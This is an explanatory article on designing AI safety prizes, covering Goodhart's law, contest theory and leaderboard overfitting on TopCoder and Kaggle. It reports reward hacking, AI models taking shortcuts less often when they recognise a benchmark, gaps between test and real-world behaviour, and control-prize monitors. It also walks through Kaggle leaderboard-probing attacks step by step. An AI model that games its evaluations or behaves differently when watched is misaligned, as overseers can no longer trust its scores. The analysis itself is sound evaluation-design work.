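# Designing prizes and competitions that reward safe AI rather than gameable thresholds

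## What a safety prize pays for and how it can be gamed

A prize ("pull" funding) pays for research results after they are achieved, whereas a grant ("push" funding) pays for research effort in advance. The organiser of a prize publishes rules, entrants compete largely at their own expense, and only those whose work meets the rules get the money. The British government offered a prize in 1714 for a method of measuring longitude, and states, companies and charities have since offered them for spacecraft, refrigerators and self-driving cars. A safety prize is meant to make AI systems safer, and may pay for a system, a test, a research idea or a company's conduct.

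In a hypothetical contest, an organiser offers $1 million for any chatbot that refuses at least 99 percent of 500 dangerous requests. One entrant's chatbot initially refuses 410 of them, or 82 percent. The entrant reads the failures, notices that nearly all the requests contain one of about forty terms, such as "detonator" or "nerve agent", and adds a filter that blocks any message containing one. The chatbot now refuses 497 of the 500, or 99.4 percent, and wins. On 500 new requests that ask for the same things in different words, it still refuses 82 percent, so the filter has won the prize without making anyone safer. The filter also blocks a teacher who wants to explain the treaty against nerve agents.

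The share of requests refused is a proxy, which is what a competition measures in place of what the organiser wants. Adding the filter is metric gaming, which means raising the proxy without achieving what the organiser wants. Gaming need not be dishonest, and this entrant may sincerely believe that the filter helps. The $1 million is a threshold prize, which goes to whoever reaches a score the organiser fixed in advance. A rank prize depends on order of finish, so the top entrant wins even if every score is low.

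The filter worked because the entrant could read the 500 requests. An organiser can prevent that by basing the final ranking on a held-out test, which entrants never see. But many competitions also run a public leaderboard, which ranks entries while the competition is still open. If the leaderboard uses the hidden requests, an entrant can submit forty versions of the filter, each with one more term, and learn from the changes in score which terms those requests contain.

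### When a prize suits a problem better than a grant

*AI safety prizes*, a July 2026 blog post by Delaney, gives three conditions for using a prize. The eventual winner should be unpredictable, since otherwise the funder could just pay the obvious team. A valid solution should be easy to verify. And the organiser should want publicity, because a prize that brings reputation draws more effort than its cash alone would. Safety problems differ most in how easily their solutions can be verified. Checking a mathematical proof takes far less work than finding one, while judging a policy idea can be harder than coming up with it. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with, and they knew the right answer because they had planted the trigger themselves.

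Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) points out that a prize also lets the funder pay only for success, without having to estimate what the research will cost or choose the method.

The drawbacks of a prize fall mostly on entrants and the rest of the field. Teams that hope to win keep early results and useful tools to themselves, so several of them do the same intermediate work. Researchers without savings or an employer willing to wait for results cannot spend a year working for a prize they might not win. A large prize can also draw people away from more important work. Delaney suggests offering smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that teams share those results, and providing some funding up front.

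Researchers disagree about how much duplication matters. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) cites an estimate that the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight drew at least $100 million of private money, which looks like a bargain for the funder. The economic historian Zorina Khan counts the losers' spending as a loss to society. Rethink Priorities is not convinced, since losing teams learn things and may sell what they built. Khan's objection seems stronger in AI safety than in spaceflight, because much safety work has no buyer.

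Delaney also argues that prizes let donors whose investments are growing fast keep the money invested until somebody wins, which might more than double its value. A reader replied that this works only if the funder expects better returns than the entrants do. If everyone's money doubles in a year, a researcher values £1 million now as much as £2 million next year.

All of this rests on rules of thumb. Rethink Priorities found only one study that tried to establish whether pre-announced prizes cause more invention. It covered the Royal Agricultural Society of England's competitions from 1839 to 1939. In one version of the analysis, an additional medal was associated with about 8 percent more patents. Rethink Priorities doubts that the result applies to modern prizes.

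### Goodhart's law in a competition

Even a well-chosen problem needs a written target, and organisers have set targets that were too demanding or too loose. *Innovation inducement prizes* (Williams 2012) describes a $1 million Rockefeller Foundation prize for a rapid test for two sexually transmitted infections. The test had to be 99 percent accurate, cost under 25 cents and be readable by a health worker with primary schooling and two hours' training. Nobody claimed the money, and one analyst blamed the number of requirements. In 1992 a group of electric utilities offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool met the technical specification and won, but most of the payment depended on selling 250,000 units by 1997. Buyers found the refrigerator expensive, sales fell short, and the utilities kept their money. Without the sales condition, they would have paid in full for a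 refrigerator that few people wanted.

Adding rules to a prize closes particular loopholes but can leave others open. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) includes a draft $1 million prize for a training course that raises low earners' pay by at least $15,000 a year. To prevent cherry-picking, at least half of those who start the course must finish it, and at least half of those who finish must get the raise. The draft rules don't stop a course from admitting only workers who were due a raise anyway.

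The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models this with a regulator who cannot see the true goal, *G*, and so accepts anything whose measure, *M*, is at least some threshold *c*. If the regulator pays for reaching *c*, the model describes a threshold prize. The link between *M* and *G* can then fail in four ways.

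| Variant | What breaks the link | Invented competition example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is the goal plus noise, so choosing high scores also chooses lucky noise | Among 200 equally safe entries, the one that drew the easiest questions wins |
| Extremal | The link holds for ordinary entries and fails at extreme scores | Refusal rates track safety among ordinary chatbots, but the top score goes to one that refuses everything |
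| Causal | The organiser acts on the measure and leaves the goal untouched | Careful teams tended to write long safety reports, so the organiser demands fifty pages; the reports grow and the systems stay as they were |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals works on the measure | A prize for each software flaw found leads an entrant to plant flaws and report them |

The regressional effect is unavoidable because no measure is exact, but its size is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose true safety is normally distributed across entrants with variance τ², and the test adds independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ². An entrant who scores *m* points above average is then expected to be only *m* × τ²/(τ² + σ²) points safer than average. If the variances are equal, a winner who scores 20 points above average is expected to be 10 points safer than average.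 The organiser overestimates the winner's safety, but the winner is still the entrant with the highest expected safety.

A flawed measure does more harm in the adversarial variant, where people exploit it deliberately. Manheim and Garrabrant name one form of this variant after a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Prize money creates the same kind of motive, and researchers use formal models of contests to try to predict when entrants will act on it.

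Gaming can waste a prize or cause harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur (the tail of the gap's distribution). A competition has a long tail when one loophole scores more than all honest work. The standard example, repeated in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), is an AI agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race.

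An organiser could in principle detect when a proxy reward stops reflecting the true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on AI models for legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between the two over a moving window. The correlation stays near 1 while the proxy works and drifts towards 0 or below as gaming sets in. This method requires someone to measure the true reward, which in a safety competition probably means paying experts to examine a sample of entries closely.

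### Why safety is harder to score than capability

A capability contest tests whether a system can do something, and one clear success is strong evidence that it can. A safety claim concerns what a system will not do, including in situations nobody has tried. The failures that matter may be rare. A thousand clean runs cannot distinguish a system that fails once in ten thousand runs from one that never fails, and the number of runs needed grows quickly as the tolerable failure rate shrinks. Conditions after release also differ from test conditions, which is the extremal problem again. Some failures are caused by attackers, who study a defence and change tactics, so a fixed set of attacks measures resistance only to the attacks people already knew about.

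A system can also look safe by doing very little. A chatbot that refuses every request gets a perfect refusal score, and *Better Call Reward* calls this behavior in legal models "strategic abstention" in its subtitle. A safety score should therefore be paired with a measure of usefulness.

The newest difficulty is that the system may recognise the test. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set aside adversarial gaming by models because the ones it studied were too weak for it, a reason that no longer holds. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line told it that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor,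 Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, and the author calls it very tentative.

Models don't always behave better in tests than in real use, so an organiser can't simply discount every score. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how AI agents handle warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one moved scores substantially in opposite directions. This is a particular problem for prizes, because their published rules tell every entrant what the test is for.

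Results from open models are also mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 35 models, which complied with 18.0 percent of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2 percent when the prompt mentioned a grader and to 12.2 percent when it described the situation as real. Nayan and colleagues treat test scores as optimistic upper bounds on safety, but in this experiment models were slightly more careful when told the situation was real than when told about a grader. It is safer to conclude that wording can move a score by several points in either direction.

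An organiser also cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a signal inside each of six open models that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. The signal scored above 0.7 in every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers, the text showed no sign of awareness of being tested.

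### Four things a safety prize can buy

How much of this an organiser has to face depends on what the money is for.

A prize for a safer system has to score the system itself, which brings in all the difficulties above. Delaney thinks the best candidates are devices for verifying how data centres use their computing power, because an organiser can specify those in technical detail. A harder candidate is AI control, the study of how to keep a possibly hostile model from doing damage. A prize in that field could go to a weak supervisor model that flags a stronger model's malicious actions with some minimum reliability and within a fixed computing budget. A supervisor could win by flagging every action if "reliability" counted only the attacks caught.

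A prize for a better test pays for a way of finding failures, which other safety prizes can then use. The entrant writes the questions, so they can game the prize with ambiguous or badly worded ones. Such questions make every model fail, and the high failure rate looks like the discovery of a danger. Someone has to check that a model that fails the test would also do harm outside it.

Research ideas often can't be scored by running a test. Williams reports wide agreement that prizes suit basic research poorly, because nobody can define the output in advance. Delaney is pessimistic about writing a technical specification for a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Experts can judge the ideas instead, but their opinion then becomes the proxy, and entrants can study the judges' tastes and write to please them.

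A prize can reward a company for safer conduct, such as admitting outside testers, reporting incidents or delaying a risky release. But the company holds most of the evidence about its own conduct, may be paid for what it had already planned to do, and can change course after it is paid. The utilities' refrigerator prize suggests a partial answer to the last problem. The organiser can use a holdback, paying part of the prize only after the company has passed later checks.

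## What contest theory predicts about effort, risk and gaming

Contest theory is the part of economics that studies how people behave when their pay depends on beating a rival or a standard. In its models, an entrant weighs the effort and money an action takes against how much it raises the chance of winning. This comparison is enough to predict how hard entrants will work, how much they will gamble, and how much of their work will go into raising the score instead of achieving the goal.

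### How prizes and luck determine effort

Lazear and Rosen introduced the basic model in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). They wanted to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not. They argued that the president's salary works as a prize that motivates everyone who might one day get the job.

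In the model, two equally able entrants compete. Each chooses an effort, *e*, and receives a score equal to *e* plus luck, which averages zero. The higher score earns W1 and the lower score earns W2. Effort costs c(*e*), and each further unit costs more than the last. Both entrants then work until

c′(*e*) = (W1 − W2)g(0)

The left side, c′(*e*), is the cost of one more unit of effort. On the right, W1 − W2 is the gap between the prizes, and g is the probability density of the difference between the two entrants' luck. When the entrants are level, one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by g(0), so the right side is what that unit earns on average.

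Suppose two entrants compete for a $100,000 prize, the loser gets nothing, and raising one's expected score by *e* points costs $200 × *e*². If each entrant's luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, one more point raises an evenly matched entrant's chance of winning by about g(0) = 1/(2σ√π). With σ = 5, that is 5.6 percentage points, worth about $5,640, so each entrant improves by 14.1 points and spends about $39,800. With σ = 10, an extra point is worth half as much, so each entrant improves by only 7.05 points and spends about $9,900, although the prize is the same.

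In a safety prize, luck includes the choice of test questions, random variation in a model's answers and the tastes of whichever judge reads the entry. A noisy test overstates the winner's safety, as the regressional form of Goodhart's law predicts, and gives entrants less reason to work. Quadrupling the number of independent questions halves the luck from the choice of questions. If that were the only source of luck, the longer test would double effort in this example, as would doubling the prize.

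In the formula, effort depends on the gap between the prizes, not their size. A consolation prize makes people more willing to enter, but if the organiser takes it out of the first prize, entrants work less. Splitting the $100,000 into prizes of $80,000 and $20,000 narrows the gap to $60,000, which reduces effort by 40 percent.

A contest can also have too little luck. If σ were close to zero, an entrant could win by doing slightly more work than the other, and each would keep outdoing the other until the work was no longer worth the prize. One entrant would then do better to give up, but that would let the other relax, so no pair of efforts is stable. Lazear and Rosen conclude that a contest works only when chance plays a significant part.

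In contest theory, a fixed standard can motivate people just as well as a rival can, so the choice between a threshold prize and a rank prize depends largely on what the organiser can measure. Ranking requires less information than scoring, because a judge may be able to tell which of two systems is safer without knowing how safe either is. This favours rank prizes in safety, where absolute scores are hard to trust, although a rank prize pays out even when every entry is dangerous.

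### When entrants gamble

Lazear and Rosen assume that entrants cannot choose how much their scores vary. Real entrants can, for example by choosing an untried method over a familiar one. Take a threshold prize that requires a score of *T*, and an entrant whose score is normally distributed with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ. The chance of winning is

1 − Φ((*T* − μ)/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. With a threshold of 90, three entrants face very different choices:

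| Expected score, μ | Chance with σ = 5 | Chance with σ = 10 | Effect of more spread, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 0% | 0.1% | +0.1 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 15.9% | +13.6 |
| 95 | 84.1% | 69.1% | −15.0 |

The entrant who expects to score 80 is two standard deviations short of the threshold with the safer method and one short with the riskier method, so choosing the riskier method multiplies the chance of winning by seven. The entrant who expects 95 is already above the threshold, so the riskier method only lowers the chance of winning. The entrant who expects 60 has little chance with either method.

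Repeated tries have a similar effect. An entrant with a 2.3 percent chance of passing each time has about a 37 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.977²⁰), or 97 percent with the riskier method. The same calculation applies to 20 equally mediocre entrants who get one try each, so an organiser can pay for a score of 90 and receive a system that averages 80. Requiring the winner to pass one retest on fresh questions cuts the 37 percent to less than 1 percent. The retest would also lower a good entrant's chance of winning on a single try, from 84 to 71 percent for one with a true average of 95 and a spread of 5.

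Whether gambling by contestants is bad depends on whether it affects the system's safety or only its test result. An untried training method may produce a much safer system or a much worse one, and an organiser who can discard the failures may benefit from the attempt. If only the test result varies, the winner is lucky and its system is no safer than before. A safety organiser also has to consider what happens to the failures, since a company whose experimental chatbot loses the competition may release it anyway.

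Prizes awarded by rank encourage risk-taking even between equally matched entrants. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) lets the entrants in Lazear and Rosen's model choose their spread as well as their effort, and finds that they take too much risk and do little work. The $100,000 example helps explain this. Suppose the entrants see each other's choice of method before deciding how hard to work. If both move from a spread of 5 to a spread of 10, each saves almost $30,000 in effort and still wins half the time. Either can start the change without the other's agreement, because even if only one switches, luck matters more for both and each entrant's spending falls from $39,800 to about $15,900.

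Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the entrant with the most moderate result, such as the one closest to a target. This discourages gambling, because an entrant whose expected score equals the target will land within 5 points of it 68 percent of the time with a spread of 5, but only 38 percent of the time with a spread of 10. A safety prize with this rule would reject an entry for being too safe, which makes sense only where a very high score is itself a bad sign, as a refusal rate of 100 percent may be.

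Hvide's prediction assumes that entrants judge their own abilities correctly. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) finds that entrants who overestimate what their ability contributes can choose less risk than rational entrants. Confidence is common among people who enter competitions, so it is hard to predict from the prize alone how much they will gamble.

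Weightlifting makes it unusually easy to measure risk-taking separately from performance, because lifters must announce each weight before they attempt it. Each competitor gets three attempts at each of two lifts and knows the current ranking throughout. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) compares lifters at different ranks. Risk-taking followed an inverted U, with lifters just behind the leaders taking the most risk. Lifters also performed worse when they were close to the top, although they had the most to gain there.

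The threshold formula gives the same pattern if the leader's total is the threshold. Gambling most helps those moderately behind, does little for those far behind and hurts those in front. A public leaderboard gives entrants in a safety competition the same kind of information, so the organiser should expect the riskiest late changes from teams just short of a prize.

### What entrants do when gaming raises the score

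So far, a higher expected score has meant a better entry. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study people who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Their leading example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers may work harder, but they may also neglect pupils' curiosity and writing to teach whatever is on the test. Some even cheat, like a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 after giving pupils the answers to a statewide test.

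A small example shows how this works in a competition. An entrant does an amount *s* of real safety work and an amount *g* of gaming (this *g* has nothing to do with the density in the effort formula). The score is *s* + *kg*, where *k* is the number of points that a unit of gaming adds. The work costs (*s*² + *g*²)/2, and the organiser pays β per point. The entrant therefore chooses *s* and *g* to maximise

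β(*s* + *kg*) − (*s*² + *g*²)/2

After *s* units of safety work, one more unit earns the entrant β and costs *s*, so the entrant stops at *s* = β. After *g* units of gaming, one more unit earns *k*β and costs *g*, so the entrant stops at *g* = *k*β. The score, *s* + *kg*, is then β + *k*²β. If *k* = 3, the entrant does three times as much gaming as safety work, and each unit of gaming adds three times as many points, so gaming accounts for nine tenths of the score.

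A bigger prize leaves this fraction unchanged. Doubling β doubles the safety work, the gaming and the score, so an organiser who looks only at scores will think the extra money worked well. Suppose a unit of safety work is worth 1 to society and gaming is worth nothing. The best β, which maximises the value of the safety work minus the cost of all the work, including the gaming, is then 1/(1 + *k*²).

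| Points per unit of gaming, *k* | Gaming as a share of the score | Best pay per point, β | Net value at that pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With *k* = 3, an organiser who ignored gaming and paid the full value of 1 per point would get one unit of safety work and three units of gaming, for a net value of −4. The organiser would do much better to make the test harder to game, because lowering *k* from 3 to 1 multiplies the best achievable value by five and makes a larger prize worth offering. Holmstrom and Milgrom note briefly that when manipulation wastes resources, the best incentives balance that waste against the real work they produce.

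The result is worse if gaming does harm, the case described by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong form of Goodhart's law. With *k* = 3, the organiser should offer no prize if a unit of gaming does at least a third as much harm as a unit of safety work does good.

The example assumes payment for each point, but the same logic applies to a prize for the winner. In a contest between two entrants, the prize gap times the density of luck replaces β as the value of one more point. Suppose an entrant with *k* = 3 competes against one who refuses to game. Both do the same amount of real safety work, but the gamer's expected score is ten times as high. The gamer will usually win, and the honest entrant may not enter next time. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) extends the problem to contests with many entrants of differing ability.

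Holmstrom and Milgrom also identify a case in which the best payment for a measured task is zero even though nobody cheats. A homeowner wants a building contractor to finish on time, which is easy to check, and to work carefully, which is not. The job is worthless without care. The contractor enjoys working up to a point and finds an hour on either task equally tiring. For a fixed fee, the contractor will divide the time as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even the smallest bonus for speed, the contractor puts all the effort into speed.

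That result depends on the two tasks being perfect substitutes, and a small bonus would probably shift only some of the contractor's attention. Still, many researchers would work on safety without a prize, and a prize for one measurable part of the problem could draw them away from parts that nobody knows how to score. The effect reverses if doing one task makes the other easier. Finding the causes of failures on a test may help a team prevent other failures, in which case paying for the measured work also improves the unmeasured work.

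There are other ways to direct attention besides paying for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can restrict competing activities, and a disqualification rule does something similar by removing the reward for gaming. Audits can also deter gaming if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain. An employer can also divide the work, giving easily measured tasks to people on strong incentives and the other tasks to people on fixed pay. A safety funder could similarly offer prizes for the measurable work and grants to different teams for the rest.

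Their evidence is indirect and comes from ordinary business. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profits, while franchisees of the same chains kept at least 90 percent of their sales after royalties. In the model, a manager with a large sales bonus would neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that someone else owns. The pay pattern is consistent with this, but other explanations could fit too, and data on restaurants can't show how much people would game a safety test.

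### How many entrants to admit and what to tell them

In early models of research contests, small contests worked best. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, modelled firms that pay for repeated attempts at an innovation and submit their best result. Each additional firm lowers the others' chance of winning, so every firm puts in less effort, and the organiser gains by restricting entry. In some later models, the best number of entrants is two.

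Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, argue that an organiser can benefit from having many different attempts even when each entrant makes less effort. The clearest case is a problem that entrants can solve only by trial and error, such as finding a pill that reduces grey hair. Every experiment is equally likely to give the best result, so an entrant's chance of winning equals its share of all the experiments. If the prize is $100,000 and an experiment costs $1,000, two entrants will run 25 experiments each, or 50 altogether. Twenty entrants will run fewer than five each but 95 altogether, so the organiser gets a better winner.

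Terwiesch and Xu find that when the organiser cares only about the best entry, open entry is always best for trial-and-error problems and for problems that call for fresh ideas. For routine engineering, where entrants differ mainly in expertise, open entry is best only if the chance of attracting a better expert outweighs the lost effort. If the organiser cares about the average entry instead, open entry is not optimal for any of the three types of problem.

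A prize for a safety test or a research idea usually aims to produce the best possible entry, because one good answer is enough. A prize for companies' conduct cannot focus only on the best company, because even the most careful company cannot prevent an accident at a careless one. Models of the race between AI companies cover this second case.

The case for open entry also assumes that the best score belongs to the best entry. If 100 entrants are equally safe and the test's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the top score will be about 12.5 points above their true level on average, compared with 2.8 points for two entrants. More entrants bring more good ideas but also more lucky scores. An organiser who opens a safety prize to everyone therefore needs a more precise final test than one who invites two teams.

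Terwiesch and Xu also find that, for trial-and-error problems and problems that call for ideas, a single prize for the winner works better than two smaller prizes. This result assumes that entrants are indifferent to risk, which is more plausible for a large company than for a researcher living on savings. Terwiesch and Xu further find that a prize that grows with the quality of the solution can do better than a fixed sum. But if the test can be gamed, paying more for a higher score also increases the reward for gaming.

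The organiser must also decide whether to reveal a success before the deadline. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) studies contests in which nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. Entrants lose hope as their own attempts fail. If the organiser announces any success immediately, entrants can infer from silence that everyone else has failed so far, and they lose hope faster. If the organiser keeps successes secret, entrants can't draw that inference, but those competing for a single prize have to worry that somebody has already won it.

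Halac and colleagues find that when the first to succeed takes the whole prize, it is best to announce a success immediately. Under some conditions, though, the organiser can get more innovation by hiding successes until the deadline and then splitting the prize equally among everyone who succeeded. Entrants keep trying because a late success still earns a share. This also suits safety work, where several independent solutions are more reassuring than one, but a working defence may stay unused for months while the contest continues.

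### Testing the theory on TopCoder

The company TopCoder runs regular programming events that come close to an experiment on the number of entrants. It divides several hundred programmers into virtual rooms of at most 20 and gives every room the same three problems to solve in 75 minutes. Programmers compete for rank mainly within their own room. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied 645 problems from the elite division between 2001 and 2007. It counted each room's work on one problem as a contest, for a total of 9,661.

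Almost all the rooms had 15 to 20 competitors. The number varied because entrants did not divide evenly into groups of 20 and because some registrants did not turn up. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms working on the same problem and adjusted for competitors' skill ratings, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of an additional rival.

Each additional rival lowered the average score by 4.63 points, from a mean of about 283. The drop was 9.39 points at the 90th percentile and 1.74 at the 25th. The top score in the room fell by 0.88 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results support both predictions, since people did worse when they faced more rivals, and having more people in the room made up for most of the loss at the top.

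The type of problem mattered a great deal. About half the problems belonged to a single field, such as simple math or sorting, and had a standard approach. In one, competitors had to work out how many playing cards it takes to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82 percent of the 264 submissions were correct. Other problems combined several fields, such as one about basketball strategy that required geometry, graph theory and math. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a solution and 47 passed.

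| Change in score per additional rival | Single-field problems | Multi-field problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the room | −8.07 | −2.32 |
| Top score in the room | −5.46 | +2.19 |

The difference between the two types is clearer than the gain of 2.19, which combines two estimates with standard errors of 2.4 and 3.1 points. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that organisers should reserve open entry for highly uncertain problems. Much AI safety research is that uncertain. Running a known set of checks on a finished system probably isn't, and a few invited teams might do it better than an open contest would.

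Only about a third of the contests offered cash. In the rest, the average score fell by a similar 5.74 points per rival, so money was not the main reason for these results. Programmers also cared about their public ratings, which companies such as Google and Microsoft used in recruitment. A safety prize that publishes a ranking is therefore likely to encourage competitive behaviour, and possibly gaming, even if the cash is modest.

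TopCoder also gave competitors 15 minutes after the programming phase to read the code of others in their room and challenge it with a test case meant to break it. A successful challenge earned 50 points and removed all the victim's points for that problem, while the challenger lost 25 points for a failed one. TopCoder then added successful test cases to the tests for everyone's code. Boudreau and colleagues found almost the same effect of rivals when they used the scores from before the challenges, so the challenges do not explain the result. Rewarding rivals for finding flaws is attractive for a safety competition because they have a reason to look hard.

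The biggest source of trouble in a safety prize is a wide gap between the proxy and the goal, and neither TopCoder nor weightlifting has one. A program that passes hundreds of test cases usually works, and a lifter's total is exactly what the sport is meant to measure. Weightlifting does have a serious gaming problem, doping, but announced weights give no information about it. So these studies support the predictions about effort and risk but don't test the multitask model.

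The stakes and timescales differ too. A lifter who chooses too much weight loses an attempt, and a programmer with a bad idea loses 75 minutes. An unsafe AI system can pass its test, win the prize and, perhaps months later, harm people who never entered the competition. Boudreau and colleagues note that they studied individuals solving small problems and could not observe companies deciding how much to invest, which is the decision a large safety prize would need to influence.

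## Leaderboard overfitting and disqualified winners on Kaggle

Kaggle is a website that has hosted machine-learning competitions since 2010. Its entrants can study a score for months, whereas TopCoder's programmers had 75 minutes to work on a problem. Some Kaggle entrants have found ways to raise their score without building a better model.

### How a Kaggle competition works

The organiser of a typical competition publishes a training set, in which every example has its correct answer, or label, and a test set without labels. Entrants build a model from the training set, use it to predict the missing labels and upload their predictions for Kaggle to score.

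Kaggle divides the test set into two parts, shuffled together so that entrants do not know which examples belong to which. The score on one part appears immediately on the public leaderboard. The other, held-out part decides the final ranking after the deadline. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a competition to predict the quality of photos, in which 200 teams uploaded 1,830 sets of predictions for 12,000 test examples. The public leaderboard used 3,600 of these and the final ranking used the other 8,400.

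Kaggle also limits how often a team can submit, because each score reveals a little about the hidden labels. Rounding the score can help too, but in 2015 Kaggle rounded only to the fifth decimal place. If the public part has 4,000 examples, one more correct answer raises the accuracy by 0.00025, which is visible at that precision.

### How repeated submissions leak the hidden answers

Suppose a test has 12,000 examples with yes-or-no answers, of which 4,000 count towards the public leaderboard. An entrant can change one answer, resubmit and see whether the score changes. If it rises, the new answer is right. If it falls, the old one was. If it stays the same, the example doesn't count towards the public leaderboard. This takes one submission per example.

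Blum and Hardt describe a faster attack that requires no model and no knowledge of which examples count:

1. Submit many sets of random answers. Each will get about half the public labels right, give or take 0.8 percentage points.
2. Discard every set that scored below 50 percent. Those that remain match the public labels slightly more than half the time, about 50.6 percent on average.
3. For each example, submit the answer that most of the remaining sets gave.

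The vote adds up many small advantages. After 1,000 random submissions, the combined answers should score about 61 percent on the public leaderboard, while an entrant who used the 1,000 submissions to change one answer at a time would score about 54 percent. Both entrants would score about 50 percent on the held-out test, because they have learned nothing about its labels.

Some scoring rules reveal the test labels much faster. Log loss, which Kaggle often uses, scores entrants on the probability they give to each correct answer. An entrant can assign a different probability to each example in a small batch, so that every possible combination of labels produces a different score, and then work out all the labels in the batch from the score of one submission. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill used this method to achieve a perfect score and fourth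 place among 848 contestants in the first stage of a cancer-screening competition, without using the training data.

Entrants can overfit a leaderboard without deliberately attacking it. An entrant who tries 100 small changes and keeps those that raise the public score will keep some that raised it only by luck. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score, and it led the public leaderboard but finished eighth.

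### How the Ladder limits the leak

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows an entrant a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. Suppose an entrant's best accuracy is 80 percent and the margin is half a percentage point. If the next submission scores 71 or 80.3 percent, the entrant still sees 80 percent. If it scores 80.7 percent, the entrant sees 80.5 percent, because the Ladder rounds new scores to the nearest half point.

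The random-answer attack depends on telling a 50.3 percent submission from a 49.8 percent one, and the Ladder usually hides that difference. With a margin of half a point, the Ladder also limits the displayed score to at most about 200 changes between 0 and 100 percent, however many submissions the entrant makes.

In a second version of the Ladder, the organiser need not choose the margin in advance, because it depends on how much the new submission differs from the previous best. If exactly one of the two is right on 400 of 4,000 examples, the new submission must get about 20 more answers right than the old one.

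Under ordinary scoring, the random-answer attack can inflate the best public score by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of public examples. The Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3). Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 therefore multiplies the inflation by 10, but the Ladder's error bound by only about 1.26. Blum and Hardt also prove that no scoring method can reduce the error below an amount proportional to (log *k*/*n*)^(1/2).

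They then applied the Ladder to 1,785 valid submissions from the photo competition. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred there, so this test shows that the Ladder barely distorts a ranking that is already sound. The evidence that it stops cheating comes from the simulated attack, in which the Ladder's scores stayed accurate while ordinary leaderboard scores became badly inflated.

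The Ladder does not show entrants small improvements, even real ones, and its guarantee weakens if one person uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so an organiser still has to check who is behind each one.

### How much overfitting occurs in practice

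*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019), the first large study of the question, found that public leaderboards were mostly reliable, even though these attacks suggest they shouldn't be. It examined 120 Kaggle competitions that asked entrants to sort examples into categories and drew at least 1,000 submissions each. It compared each submission's public score with its score on the held-out test. If entrants had tuned heavily to the public examples, the public scores would be higher.

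The most detailed analysis, by Roelofs and colleagues, covers 34 Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy. Across all submissions, public and held-out scores rose together in every competition but one, where the organisers had not split the test set at random. The top 10 percent of submissions should be the most overfitted. Their public scores were about 1 percentage point too high in a competition to predict insurance purchases, and too low by about the same amount in one on speech recognition.

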